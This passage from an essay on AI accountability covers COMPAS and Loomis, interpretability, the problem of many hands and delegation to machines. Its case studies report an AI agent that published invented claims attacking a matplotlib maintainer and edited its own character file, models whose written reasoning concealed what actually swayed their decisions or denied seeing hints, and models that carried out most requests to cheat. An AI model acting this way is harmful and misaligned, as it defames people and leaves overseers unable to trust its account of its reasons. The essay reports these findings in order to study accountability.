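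Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighed its factors. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could check that number, but he couldn't find out how much it affected his scores. The prosecution didn't know how the method worked either. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the State believed that it only compared men with other men, and the court noted that they disagreed because the method was proprietary. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

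The supreme court ruled unanimously that using the scores had not violated his right to due process. Loomis had been able to correct the answers and to argue that other facts made the scores wrong, and the judge had seen the same copy of the report as he had. But the court restricted the tool. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry a written warning about five things:

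- Northpointe has invoked secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies ask whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool uses a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and it needs constant monitoring and adjustment.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department and not for sentencing.

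The developer of COMPAS told reporters that he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

These safeguards leave the tool opaque and make the judge give the account instead. That works reasonably well for the sentence, which the judge must be able to defend without the score, but it does little to explain the score itself. A judge who is told that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know by how much or in which direction. If the score never changes the sentence, it is hard to see why the judge needs it. If it sometimes does, the defendant whose sentence it changed has no explanation of the score.

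The court caused some of the opacity itself. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem". At the hearing the justices repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without comment. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Northpointe was unable to explain its own method. The court could have obtained the weights by demanding them and examining them in private, so the gap in this case was a shortfall rather than a structural gap.

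### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody built or bought it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough. A forum can examine that decision without understanding how the system works internally.

The forum can first examine the design, asking what the system was for, which alternatives its makers considered, why they rejected them, and which tests the system passed. In safety-critical fields, engineers already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. The forum can then examine the system's behaviour by comparing its inputs with its outputs and with what happened afterwards. Kroll adds that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, so that an investigator can run the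 same decision again. Kroll considers it malpractice when an operator cannot reproduce a decision that ought to be reproducible, or uses inadequate technology and then calls the bad results inscrutable.

Kroll's argument depends on the difference between explaining how a mechanism works and justifying its use. One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. An engineer might fully explain how a good coat raised someone's score, but that would not justify lending on that basis, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. It is also possible to justify using something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with good reason, before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The bank owes the applicant mainly a justification for relying on this model for this decision, given what it knew about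 the model's errors.

The two aren't fully independent, though, because a model may score well in tests only because of the coats, and the bank's justification fails once somebody finds this out. Kroll relies on careful validation to catch such problems, but validation will catch this one only if the testers think to look at clothes.

The history of COMPAS gives some support to the idea that inscrutability is a choice. Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, Wisconsin could have had similar predictions from a short formula. Nguyen and colleagues count opacity among the conditions that can put accountability out of reach, but they also report sources that trace it to commercial secrecy. Companies maintain that secrecy because it is profitable, and a court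 can end it.

Kroll concedes that the people who need information about a system's design generally can't get it, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover the whole mechanism. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for what institutions should demand than as a description of what they receive. It also fits software written for one job better than a general-purpose language model, whose maker may never have thought about the job it is given. But a bank that uses such a model to judge loan applications has chosen that job, and can test the model for it. It would be a weak defense for the bank to say that the maker doesn't understand the model either.

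### Whether one person can show that her case went wrong

All this is more useful to a regulator than to the applicant. If the bank proves that its model is right about 95 borrowers in every 100, she will still want to know whether she is one of the other five. Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation, arguing that it gives people little understanding of particular decisions and draws attention away from discrimination against groups. The applicant might reply that the decision harmed her individually, since she lost her flat.

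Loomis was in the same position. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because the tools don't account for some circumstances. He could not show that his case was in that 10%, except by arguing generally that the score was too high.

How much she can show depends on what went wrong. If the bank had the wrong income on file, she needs to see the data, and Kroll notes that US credit law already provides for notices that let people review such decisions. If the bank ran an outdated version of the model, stored records will show that. If she suspects that her surname or postcode affected the decision, somebody can change that detail and run the application again. These checks don't require anyone to interpret the network, but they all require the bank to have kept good records and a forum to have access to them.

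The model may have worked exactly as designed and still been wrong about her, and this is the one error that no check will reveal. Because the bank never made the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. This is a real loss for her, but it isn't due to opacity. If the bank had used a points table printed on the back of the application form, she would be just as unable to prove that she was a good risk.

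Changing a fact and running the model again is also the basis of a common kind of explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result, such as "with 3,000 euros more income, we would have approved you". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations in certain circumstances, and a bank might respond with an explanation of this kind. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people read too much into such statements. The applicant will naturally assume that 5,000 euros more would also be enough, and that the advice still holds if her savings change a little. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, so she could follow the bank's advice and be refused again. The paper proposes attaching a card that gives her an interpretation of the explanation that is valid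 for the bank's model.

### Reading a model and rerunning it

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, has made progress but has not solved the problem. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opens by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Some models may be less tangled than researchers had feared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as the artificial "features" that researchers had been training separate networks to extract. They used this finding to build a method for tracing which neurons contribute to an output.

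An account of a decision has to identify what made the difference, which requires more than a map of neurons. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether current tools can help with that. They collected odd behaviour by language models, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

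The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model and the quirk stood out as foreign to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also left out methods that intervene on a model's internals or read its weights, so their result does not show that interpretability fails in general. But it suggests that a court in 2026 would learn little about an ordinary refusal from the kinds of tools they tested.

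Editing the prompt and running the model again worked much better. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 failed in 26 of 30 attempts to state correctly the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. This is encouraging for accountability and supports Kroll's position, because a forum that can run the model may not need to examine its internals.

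Some AI behaviour may have no explanation that anyone can currently give. Karvonen and colleagues excluded cases in which trivial rewording changed the output for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna. They don't expect such changes to be predictable from anything about the model that can currently be put into words. If a loan refusal were like that, even a diligent bank or a well-equipped court couldn't give the applicant a reason for it. This is the closest that opacity comes to creating a structural gap. But repeated runs would reveal the instability, and the bank would then have to explain why it uses a nearly random process to decide who gets a loan.

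### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this might serve as an account of a decision if it mentions what drove it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by having seven models make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For the loan task they used 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model read a small sample of these and proposed facts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone of writing. For each fact, the researchers generated two versions of an application, meant to differ only in that fact, and counted how often the decision flipped and in which direction. They called an influence hidden if it was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

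Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often when finances were identical. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model rejected the first version, saying the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the second, saying good credit outweighed the same debts. Someone who read only the rejection would have found nothing wrong with it.

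A bank that copies the model's reasoning into its letter gives the applicant an account that is plausible, relevant and possibly false. This is worse for her than silence, because a forum may accept the account and close the case. Kroll gave a similar warning in 2018, noting that a system that generates explanations for its answers will also generate them for wrong answers, and that people tend to trust what comes from a machine.

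These figures have several limitations. The applications were synthetic, and a language model wrote the edits. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed facts because the edits might have changed something else. The program that judged whether a model had cited a fact agreed with the human verdict 84% of the time. The other six models brought up religion too often for any effect on them to count as hidden. All seven predate the models banks could buy at the end of 2026. Measurements also depend heavily on method. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates of faithful reasoning that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

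Other tests had similar results. *Lie to Me* also reports a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints planted in them. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint in their answers but denied seeing one.

Newer and larger models may explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain an answer by changing the input so that their own answer changed, and success correlated strongly with model size (0.87, where 1 is perfect). But Karvonen and colleagues give a reason not to expect too much of self-explanation. They trained two small models to predict their own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data predicted it equally well, which suggests that those two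 models had no special access to their own workings.

The loan experiment's result is hard to apply to an individual applicant. An effect of 3.7 percentage points means about 90 extra approvals in 2,500, and it shows up only across a great many pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, so a single flipped decision could be chance. But a forum could combine the two methods by running her application 30 times with the sentence about religion and 30 times without it, then comparing the results. If religion mattered much in her case, this would show it. She would first have to suspect that religion played a part, though, and the letter gives her no reason to.

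### The opacity of human decisions

People are opaque too. The Wisconsin court made this point in favour of COMPAS, noting that decisions such as whether to require treatment and how long supervision should last had often depended on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice. People accept a judge's justification for a sentence without asking for a description of the brain activity behind it, even though they know that the reasons someone sincerely gives are not always the ones that led to the decision.

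In one respect, human decision-makers are harder to check than software. Loomis's trial judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the supreme court relied on that statement in upholding the sentence. No one could test this by having the judge sentence Loomis again without having seen the score. But an expert with access to COMPAS could have removed an arrest from Loomis's record and seen the new score within minutes.

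On the other hand, a hidden factor in a widely used model affects every application the model handles, whereas one loan officer's quirk affects only the people who come to her desk. People also commit themselves by giving reasons. Wisconsin law requires a criminal sentence to rest on "an explained judicial reasoning process", and a higher court can overturn one that doesn't. A loan officer who tells a customer that his debts are too high will have to explain herself if she approves the next customer with the same debts. A model's written reasons commit nobody until the bank adopts them as its own, and a bank that does so without testing them doesn't know whether the reasons it is vouching for are accurate.

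## Many contributors and the shifting of blame among them

A bank that vouches for its scoring model is also vouching for other firms' work. A refused applicant might object to the data broker's repayment records, the software company's model or the bank's cut-off, and each firm can blame the other two. *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He thought it too easy to blame whoever is at the top, or the government as a whole, since neither verdict depends on what any particular official did or knew. According to the article, looking for a single culprit can also make a scapegoat of one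 person and hide the organisation's faults.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faults killed and injured patients in the 1980s. She described four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited them for machine learning in 2022.

Having many contributors makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for software. No single person in a software company makes every decision about a product. Separate teams write its parts and borrow code from outsiders, and the finished program depends on other programs. When the program controls a machine, the fault may lie in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

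Bugs are a barrier to accountability because programmers speak of them as natural hazards that nobody can help. People also blame the computer itself, and then they tend to stop asking what anyone did. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software firms own their programs but disclaim responsibility for them in their terms of service.

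Of the barriers to accountability, only the problem of many hands is about the number of contributors. The others let contributors shift their share of the blame to the nature of software, to the machine or, through contract terms, to the customer.

Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible. In 1996, calling an error a bug may have been a ploy, but a learned model is bound to make some errors. Engineers distrust one that never does, because it has probably fitted its training data too closely. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say that they expected a few errors. If someone complains about the errors as a whole, the developers can say that the system performs as promised. If its accuracy falls in use, they can call that a bug, although the cause may be that they never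 checked whether the hospital's patients resembled those in the training data. Some of these statements may be true, but people still decided that 94% was good enough, and they can explain why.

Developers can blame chance in a similar way. They usually shuffle the training examples, and Cooper and colleagues cite research on tumour detection in which the order of the examples alone made a surprising difference to how well the model performed. A developer could blame a missed tumour on the shuffling, but she could have trained the model several times and compared the results before anyone used it on patients.

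Such excuses don't always work. When journalists reported that COMPAS was biased, Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and that its tool was unbiased by one of them. Many researchers blamed unrepresentative data and developed training methods to correct for it, though they too could have treated discrimination as a bug or an unavoidable result of statistics. Because these methods exist, a developer who ignores the problem now has less of an excuse.

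### The makers of one loan model

Suppose the loan application has a box where applicants describe their work. The software company turns each description into a number using a language model that a large technology company trained on general text and released for others to adapt. Cooper and colleagues give Google's BERT as an example of such a model. The software company then combines this number with the applicant's income, debts and payment history. At least six parties have now contributed to the decision to refuse her.

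| Contributor | What it supplied | What it can explain | Whom or what it can blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Repayment records | When it counts a payment as late | The software company, for training on the records |
| Developer of the language model | A general model of text | What it trained on and which uses it had in mind | The software company, for using it to judge borrowers |
| Makers of the programming tools | Code for training and testing | Whether the code does what its manual says | Whoever used the code wrongly |
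| Software company | The scoring model | What it tested and what it left out | The bank's cut-off |
| Bank | The cut-off, and the decision that no employee reads applications | Why it relied on the model | The software company's test results |
| Loan officer | A telephone conversation with the applicant | What the screen shows | "The system" |

The language model has its own data suppliers, engineers and tools, so the table could be much longer. Because the model is general-purpose, companies can also dispute what it should be used for. If it gives cleaners low numbers, its developer can object that nobody should have used it for credit, and the software company can reply that the documentation didn't rule out that use. Cooper and colleagues think the developer could be at least partly to blame if it left the intended uses vague.

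Even the people harmed can be counted among the contributors. If the bank invites borrowers to help design the system, as some advocates of fair AI recommend, the bank can later say that borrowers approved it.

Everyone in the table can explain something, but the explanations are in six places and the applicant deals only with the bank. Cooper and colleagues think it is prohibitively difficult for an outsider to work out alone who made each component and who should have checked it. The bank is better placed because it can make disclosure a condition of buying the model, and the software company can do the same with the broker. If neither firm does this, the applicant can't find out what happened, but the cause is a badly drafted contract.

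### Missing records and entangled contributions

Lechterman disagrees with Cooper and colleagues about whether investigators can always trace a harm back through a chain of contributors. The answer depends on whether tracing is hard because nobody recorded what each party did, or because the contributions are hard to separate even when everyone knows what they were.

Records solve the first problem. If the broker changed its definition of a late payment in March and told nobody, a dated note would have been enough to find the error. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development, because an audit of the finished model may show that it treats cleaners badly but not which stage caused this.

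Responsibility is harder to assign when contributions are entangled. Suppose the applicant scored 580 and the cut-off was 600. The broker's error cost her 15 points, and the language model's misreading of her job cost her another 15. Without either mistake, she would have scored 610 and got the loan. But correcting only one would have raised her score to 595, and the bank would still have refused her. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that its own mistake made no difference, and better records would only confirm this.

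Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, analyse the same pattern with factories on a river. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish. If two factories dump 10 kg each, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. If they dump 20 kg each at the same moment, neither could have saved the fish alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible.

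Few people would excuse the factories on those grounds. Each did something wrong, and an inspector can ask each of them why. The gap comes from demanding someone whose conduct alone decided the outcome, which accountability doesn't require. The broker and the developer of the language model are accountable in the same way, since both made mistakes that they can explain. If the applicant wants compensation, some legal systems let her claim the full sum from either wrongdoer (joint and several liability), so she doesn't have to prove how the blame divides between them before she is paid.

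A case without mistakes is harder. Suppose both firms promised accuracy to within 15 points and delivered it. The bank still chose to use the two components together. It could have worked out that their errors might add up to 30 points and sent everyone within 30 points of the cut-off to a human reader. So the bank can answer for the combination even though it made neither part. The same reply works for most AI products, because somebody usually decides to combine the parts.

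When one bank refuses an applicant, the refusal may enter a broker's records and lower that person's score at a second bank, whose own refusal then goes back into the records. No firm designed this loop, and each may have used the data in a way that its regulator allows. Each firm can explain its own step, but none has to account for the whole loop unless a law assigns that duty. Having many contributors comes closest to creating a structural gap in cases like this, but even here a regulator that noticed the loop could assign the duty for the future.

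### A theorem about committees

Blame can be hard to assign within a group of people even when no computers are involved. Suppose a bank's three-member loan committee votes separately on a borrower's income, debts and payment history, and approves the loan if each point wins a majority. One member objects to the borrower's income, another to his debts and the third to his payment history, so all three would refuse the loan. But each point passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves it. The borrower later defaults and loses his house, and each member can say that she never thought he should get the money.

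*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a result that the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018. Any procedure of this kind that has neither a gap nor fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the group's decision. A procedure has a gap if a bad outcome can occur for which no member is responsible, and it has fragmented responsibility if different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Since a single voter can hardly ever guarantee an outcome, Braham and van Hees use a weaker test of responsibility than the one for the factories. In their test, a member is responsible if she failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome.

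The theorem is not specific to machines. If it describes real committees well, then boards, panels and ministries had to choose between responsibility gaps, fragmented responsibility and dictators long before AI, and a learned model only adds to the number of contributors. Fragmented responsibility is not a serious problem for accountability, because every party can still answer for its own part, as in the table of contributors to the loan model. But the applicant has to collect those answers herself or find a forum that will do it for her.

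Jiang and Naumov warn that the theorem covers only the class of procedures that Braham and van Hees studied. In many other procedures, exactly one person is responsible whenever something goes wrong, without anyone being a dictator. Making people act in a fixed order often helps. With a "give way" sign at a junction, drivers know who must decide after whom, so after a collision it is clear which of them could have prevented it.

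Having people decide in sequence doesn't always prevent a responsibility gap. In many US states, a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. Suppose the board votes against clemency, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later proves his innocence. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have overruled the board. So nobody is responsible in Jiang and Naumov's sense, even though everyone knows exactly what the board and the governor did.

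Jiang and Naumov ask who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. If the board had supported clemency, the decision would have rested with the governor alone, who would then have been responsible for refusing. The board therefore has what they call second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the gap itself. They prove that when people act once each in a fixed order, at least one of them always bears some such responsibility, perhaps of a still higher order.

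Holding people responsible for the lack of a responsible person is a useful way to think about managers who set up a process that nobody is accountable for. It is less satisfying as a verdict on a death, since it is a lesser charge than responsibility for the execution. It is also unnecessary in the clemency case, because anyone can ask the board why it voted no, and its vote was enough to ensure that the prisoner died.

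### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

All of these cases assume that people know who the members of the group are. That knowledge was the main thing missing in February 2026, when the OpenClaw agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh told the story in a series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the AI Incident Database reproduces the first.

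People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers had been receiving a flood of poor code from AI tools, so they required that a person who understood the changes be involved in any new contribution. An account called crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", then proposed a small speed improvement. It was responding to a task that, as Willison (2026) noted on his link blog, had the label "Good first issue". Shambaugh had prepared the task for beginners, and had spent longer on writing it up and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change himself. He closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having from anyone.)

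The agent answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information about him. The post presented invented details as facts and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. In a comment that Willison quotes from the matplotlib discussion, the agent wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." It later apologised, but left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

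About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. The technology magazine Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up.

Within days, software twice wrote false things about Shambaugh, first in an agent's post and then in an Ars Technica article. Nobody answered for the post, but Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 readers commented on the magazine's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. Shambaugh took this as an example of accountability working.

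The agent's owner was hard to find because OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, and it can use models from many companies. No company could therefore look up the owner or switch the agent off. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding the computer it runs on is impossible in practice.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They also switched it between models from several providers so that, as Shambaugh reports, no single company could see everything it was doing. Most of their messages to it were five to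 ten words long. When it told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the anger over the attack, they told it to act more professionally. They said they had not read the post before it went out and did not know why the agent had written it.

The agent took its character from a text file named SOUL.md, which the operator published. The file describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, to support free speech and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is, since it contains none of the tricks people normally use to get round a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

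Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had posed as an autonomous agent. The account's activity records support the first explanation. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in, too soon after the rejection for a person to have done the research by hand. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody can check their story. Shambaugh could see only the agent's public activity and had no logs of what the operator told it.

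Almost all the unanswered questions in this case went unanswered because records were missing. A history of changes to SOUL.md would show who wrote each line, and the operator's logs would show whether they asked for the attack. A register of agents would identify the operator, and Shambaugh called for rules of that kind, with liability for operators and duties for platforms to enforce them. The operator could then explain why they gave the agent so little supervision and why they left it running for six days after the attack, a question they never answered. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenClaw met 17 of the conditions for unaccountability in their 20-question diagnostic. They point out that the agent was the only actor anyone could identify, but it had an operator throughout, who hid their identity.

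The operator explained themselves in some detail, and Shambaugh could question the explanation, but the operator stayed anonymous, so the bad publicity did not fall on a named person. The agent claimed in a comment on its own website's code that its operator was less responsible than a boss would be, because a boss can dismiss an employee and an operator can only add a note to the instructions. That is false, since an operator can switch an agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the agent's account went quiet.

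### The worker nearest the machine

In most workplaces, blame may fall on someone simply because that person is easy to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019, as SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) recounts. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the firms behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Cooper and colleagues likewise describe manufacturers using "the human user as scapegoat", and mention accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature whose name suggests that it needs less attention than it does.

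The loan officer who takes the applicant's call is in this position. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed five people with jobs like hers, six clinicians and five people in management, including two members of a chain's shift crew. All of them had regularly used an AI system at work for at least three months, and they demonstrated it during interviews that lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers then compared who made the decision in each workplace, who could challenge it and who had to explain it.

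They found three arrangements. In healthcare, the AI was an assistant that flagged a shadow on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, but the clinician made the final decision and was accountable for it. In management, it acted as a manager, drawing up shifts or recommending a course of action that everybody expected the worker to follow. One participant said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

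In finance, the AI was what Lee and colleagues call an arbiter. It approved or refused the loan, and the banker had to tell the customer. SmarterArticles quotes one banker as saying, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", and another complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer might do differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system could not consider, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still have to answer for outcomes when some or all of the authority over those outcomes has passed to the AI.

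Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist but not how common they are. The researchers chose three fields that they expected to differ, so it is impossible to tell whether the clinicians kept their authority because of the AI's role or because they were doctors. The researchers also did not interview the managers who bought the systems, who might have described the bankers' powers differently. A larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which SmarterArticles also describes, found that firms expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. When workers could no longer learn from the people they explained these decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept whatever the AI produced.

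A crumple zone is easy to mistake for accountability because the loan officer answers the phone, apologises and gives an explanation, and the bank can report that it has dealt with the complaint. But she did not choose the model or the cut-off, so she can't justify either, and the applicant never reaches the people who could. If her manager disciplines her over the refusal, the consequences fall on someone who could not have prevented it.

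Common advice about AI agents could make this worse. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group reported on a panel of 29 experts, 72% of whom agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. The article recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the firm that deploys it. SmarterArticles objects that a firm can produce a name far more easily than it can govern a system. That worry is fair, but it concerns whom to name, since a named person with the power to stop the system and a right to see its records can give a real account. The clinicians in the interviews had at least the power to disregard the AI. Banks could give their loan officers some of that power, or send complaints to whoever set the cut-off.

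### Vague instructions and plausible denial

Blame also moves in the other direction, from the person who gives an order to the machine that carries it out, and this may affect what people are willing to order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents, so they could make a little money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same as in the first.

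| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

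Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who writes a rule that turns every two into a six has plainly ordered a lie, but someone can turn a dial towards profit without saying anything false and leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating morally easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

The size of the last drop is open to doubt because some participants may have set the dial at random. Only one of its seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest, so random choices would have come out honest about 14% of the time. The researchers got the same pattern when they changed the dial's labels, and when they measured the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, but random settings would have raised the reported rolls too. The fall from 95% to 75% doesn't have this problem, since random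 rules would almost never have been honest. The researchers had not expected people to cheat more when they had to give a machine explicit rules for lying.

In later experiments, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, it was not clear that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, where participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to.

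Human agents and language models differed much more in their behaviour than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to change the behaviour of the three newer models in the die-roll task. A flat prohibition on misreporting worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions.

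This matters for the problem of many hands because anyone in a long chain of people can refuse to take part. A clerk who won't falsify a report stops the fraud, or at least becomes a witness to it. Replacing the clerk with a model that complies makes the chain shorter and blame easier to trace, but it also removes a person who might have prevented the harm. It is uncertain how far this applies to current systems, because the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, the stakes were a few cents, and a firm that sells agents in late 2026 may have trained them to refuse more often.

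The experiments don't show that vague instructions let anyone avoid being held to account, since nobody questioned the participants afterwards. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A manager who hints to a clerk over lunch can deny it later. If she sets a dial to "maximize profit", she can still deny that she asked for a lie, but the program records the setting, and an investigator can ask her what she thought it would do.

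## Immature standards and the lack of a settled test

An investigator who asks the manager what she thought the dial would do still needs a test of adequate conduct to decide whether her answer is good enough. A regulator who has the bank's full explanation of the refused loan needs one too.

### How a firm can choose its own test

Sometimes there is no test for a lending model, because nobody has decided how many creditworthy people a lender may wrongly refuse. Sometimes a rule requires only that the model be "fair" or "appropriate", and the lender can choose the interpretation that suits it. In other cases there are several tests, and the lender reports only the one its model passes.

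Suppose the software company tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers. It is wrong about 360 of the 9,000 who have lived in the country for years (4%) and 140 of the 1,000 who arrived recently (14%). Overall it is right 95% of the time, so it passes a test that requires 95% accuracy but fails one that bars any group's error rate from being more than twice another's. Because the company picks the test, it can avoid a bad verdict even while publishing a true figure and keeping perfect records.

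Lechterman notes that, paradoxically, many competing standards can reduce accountability, since firms can choose whichever burdens them least. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews that counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI in 2019 and more than 100 by the end of 2020. Most of these sets favour transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm, but people interpret these terms differently, and general principles tend to hide conflicts between aims instead of resolving them.

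### Fields with settled tests

Lechterman contrasts AI with pollution, where regulations specify permitted levels. An inspector takes a reading at the factory's outflow and compares it with the limit. The factory may dispute the reading but can't replace the limit with its own.

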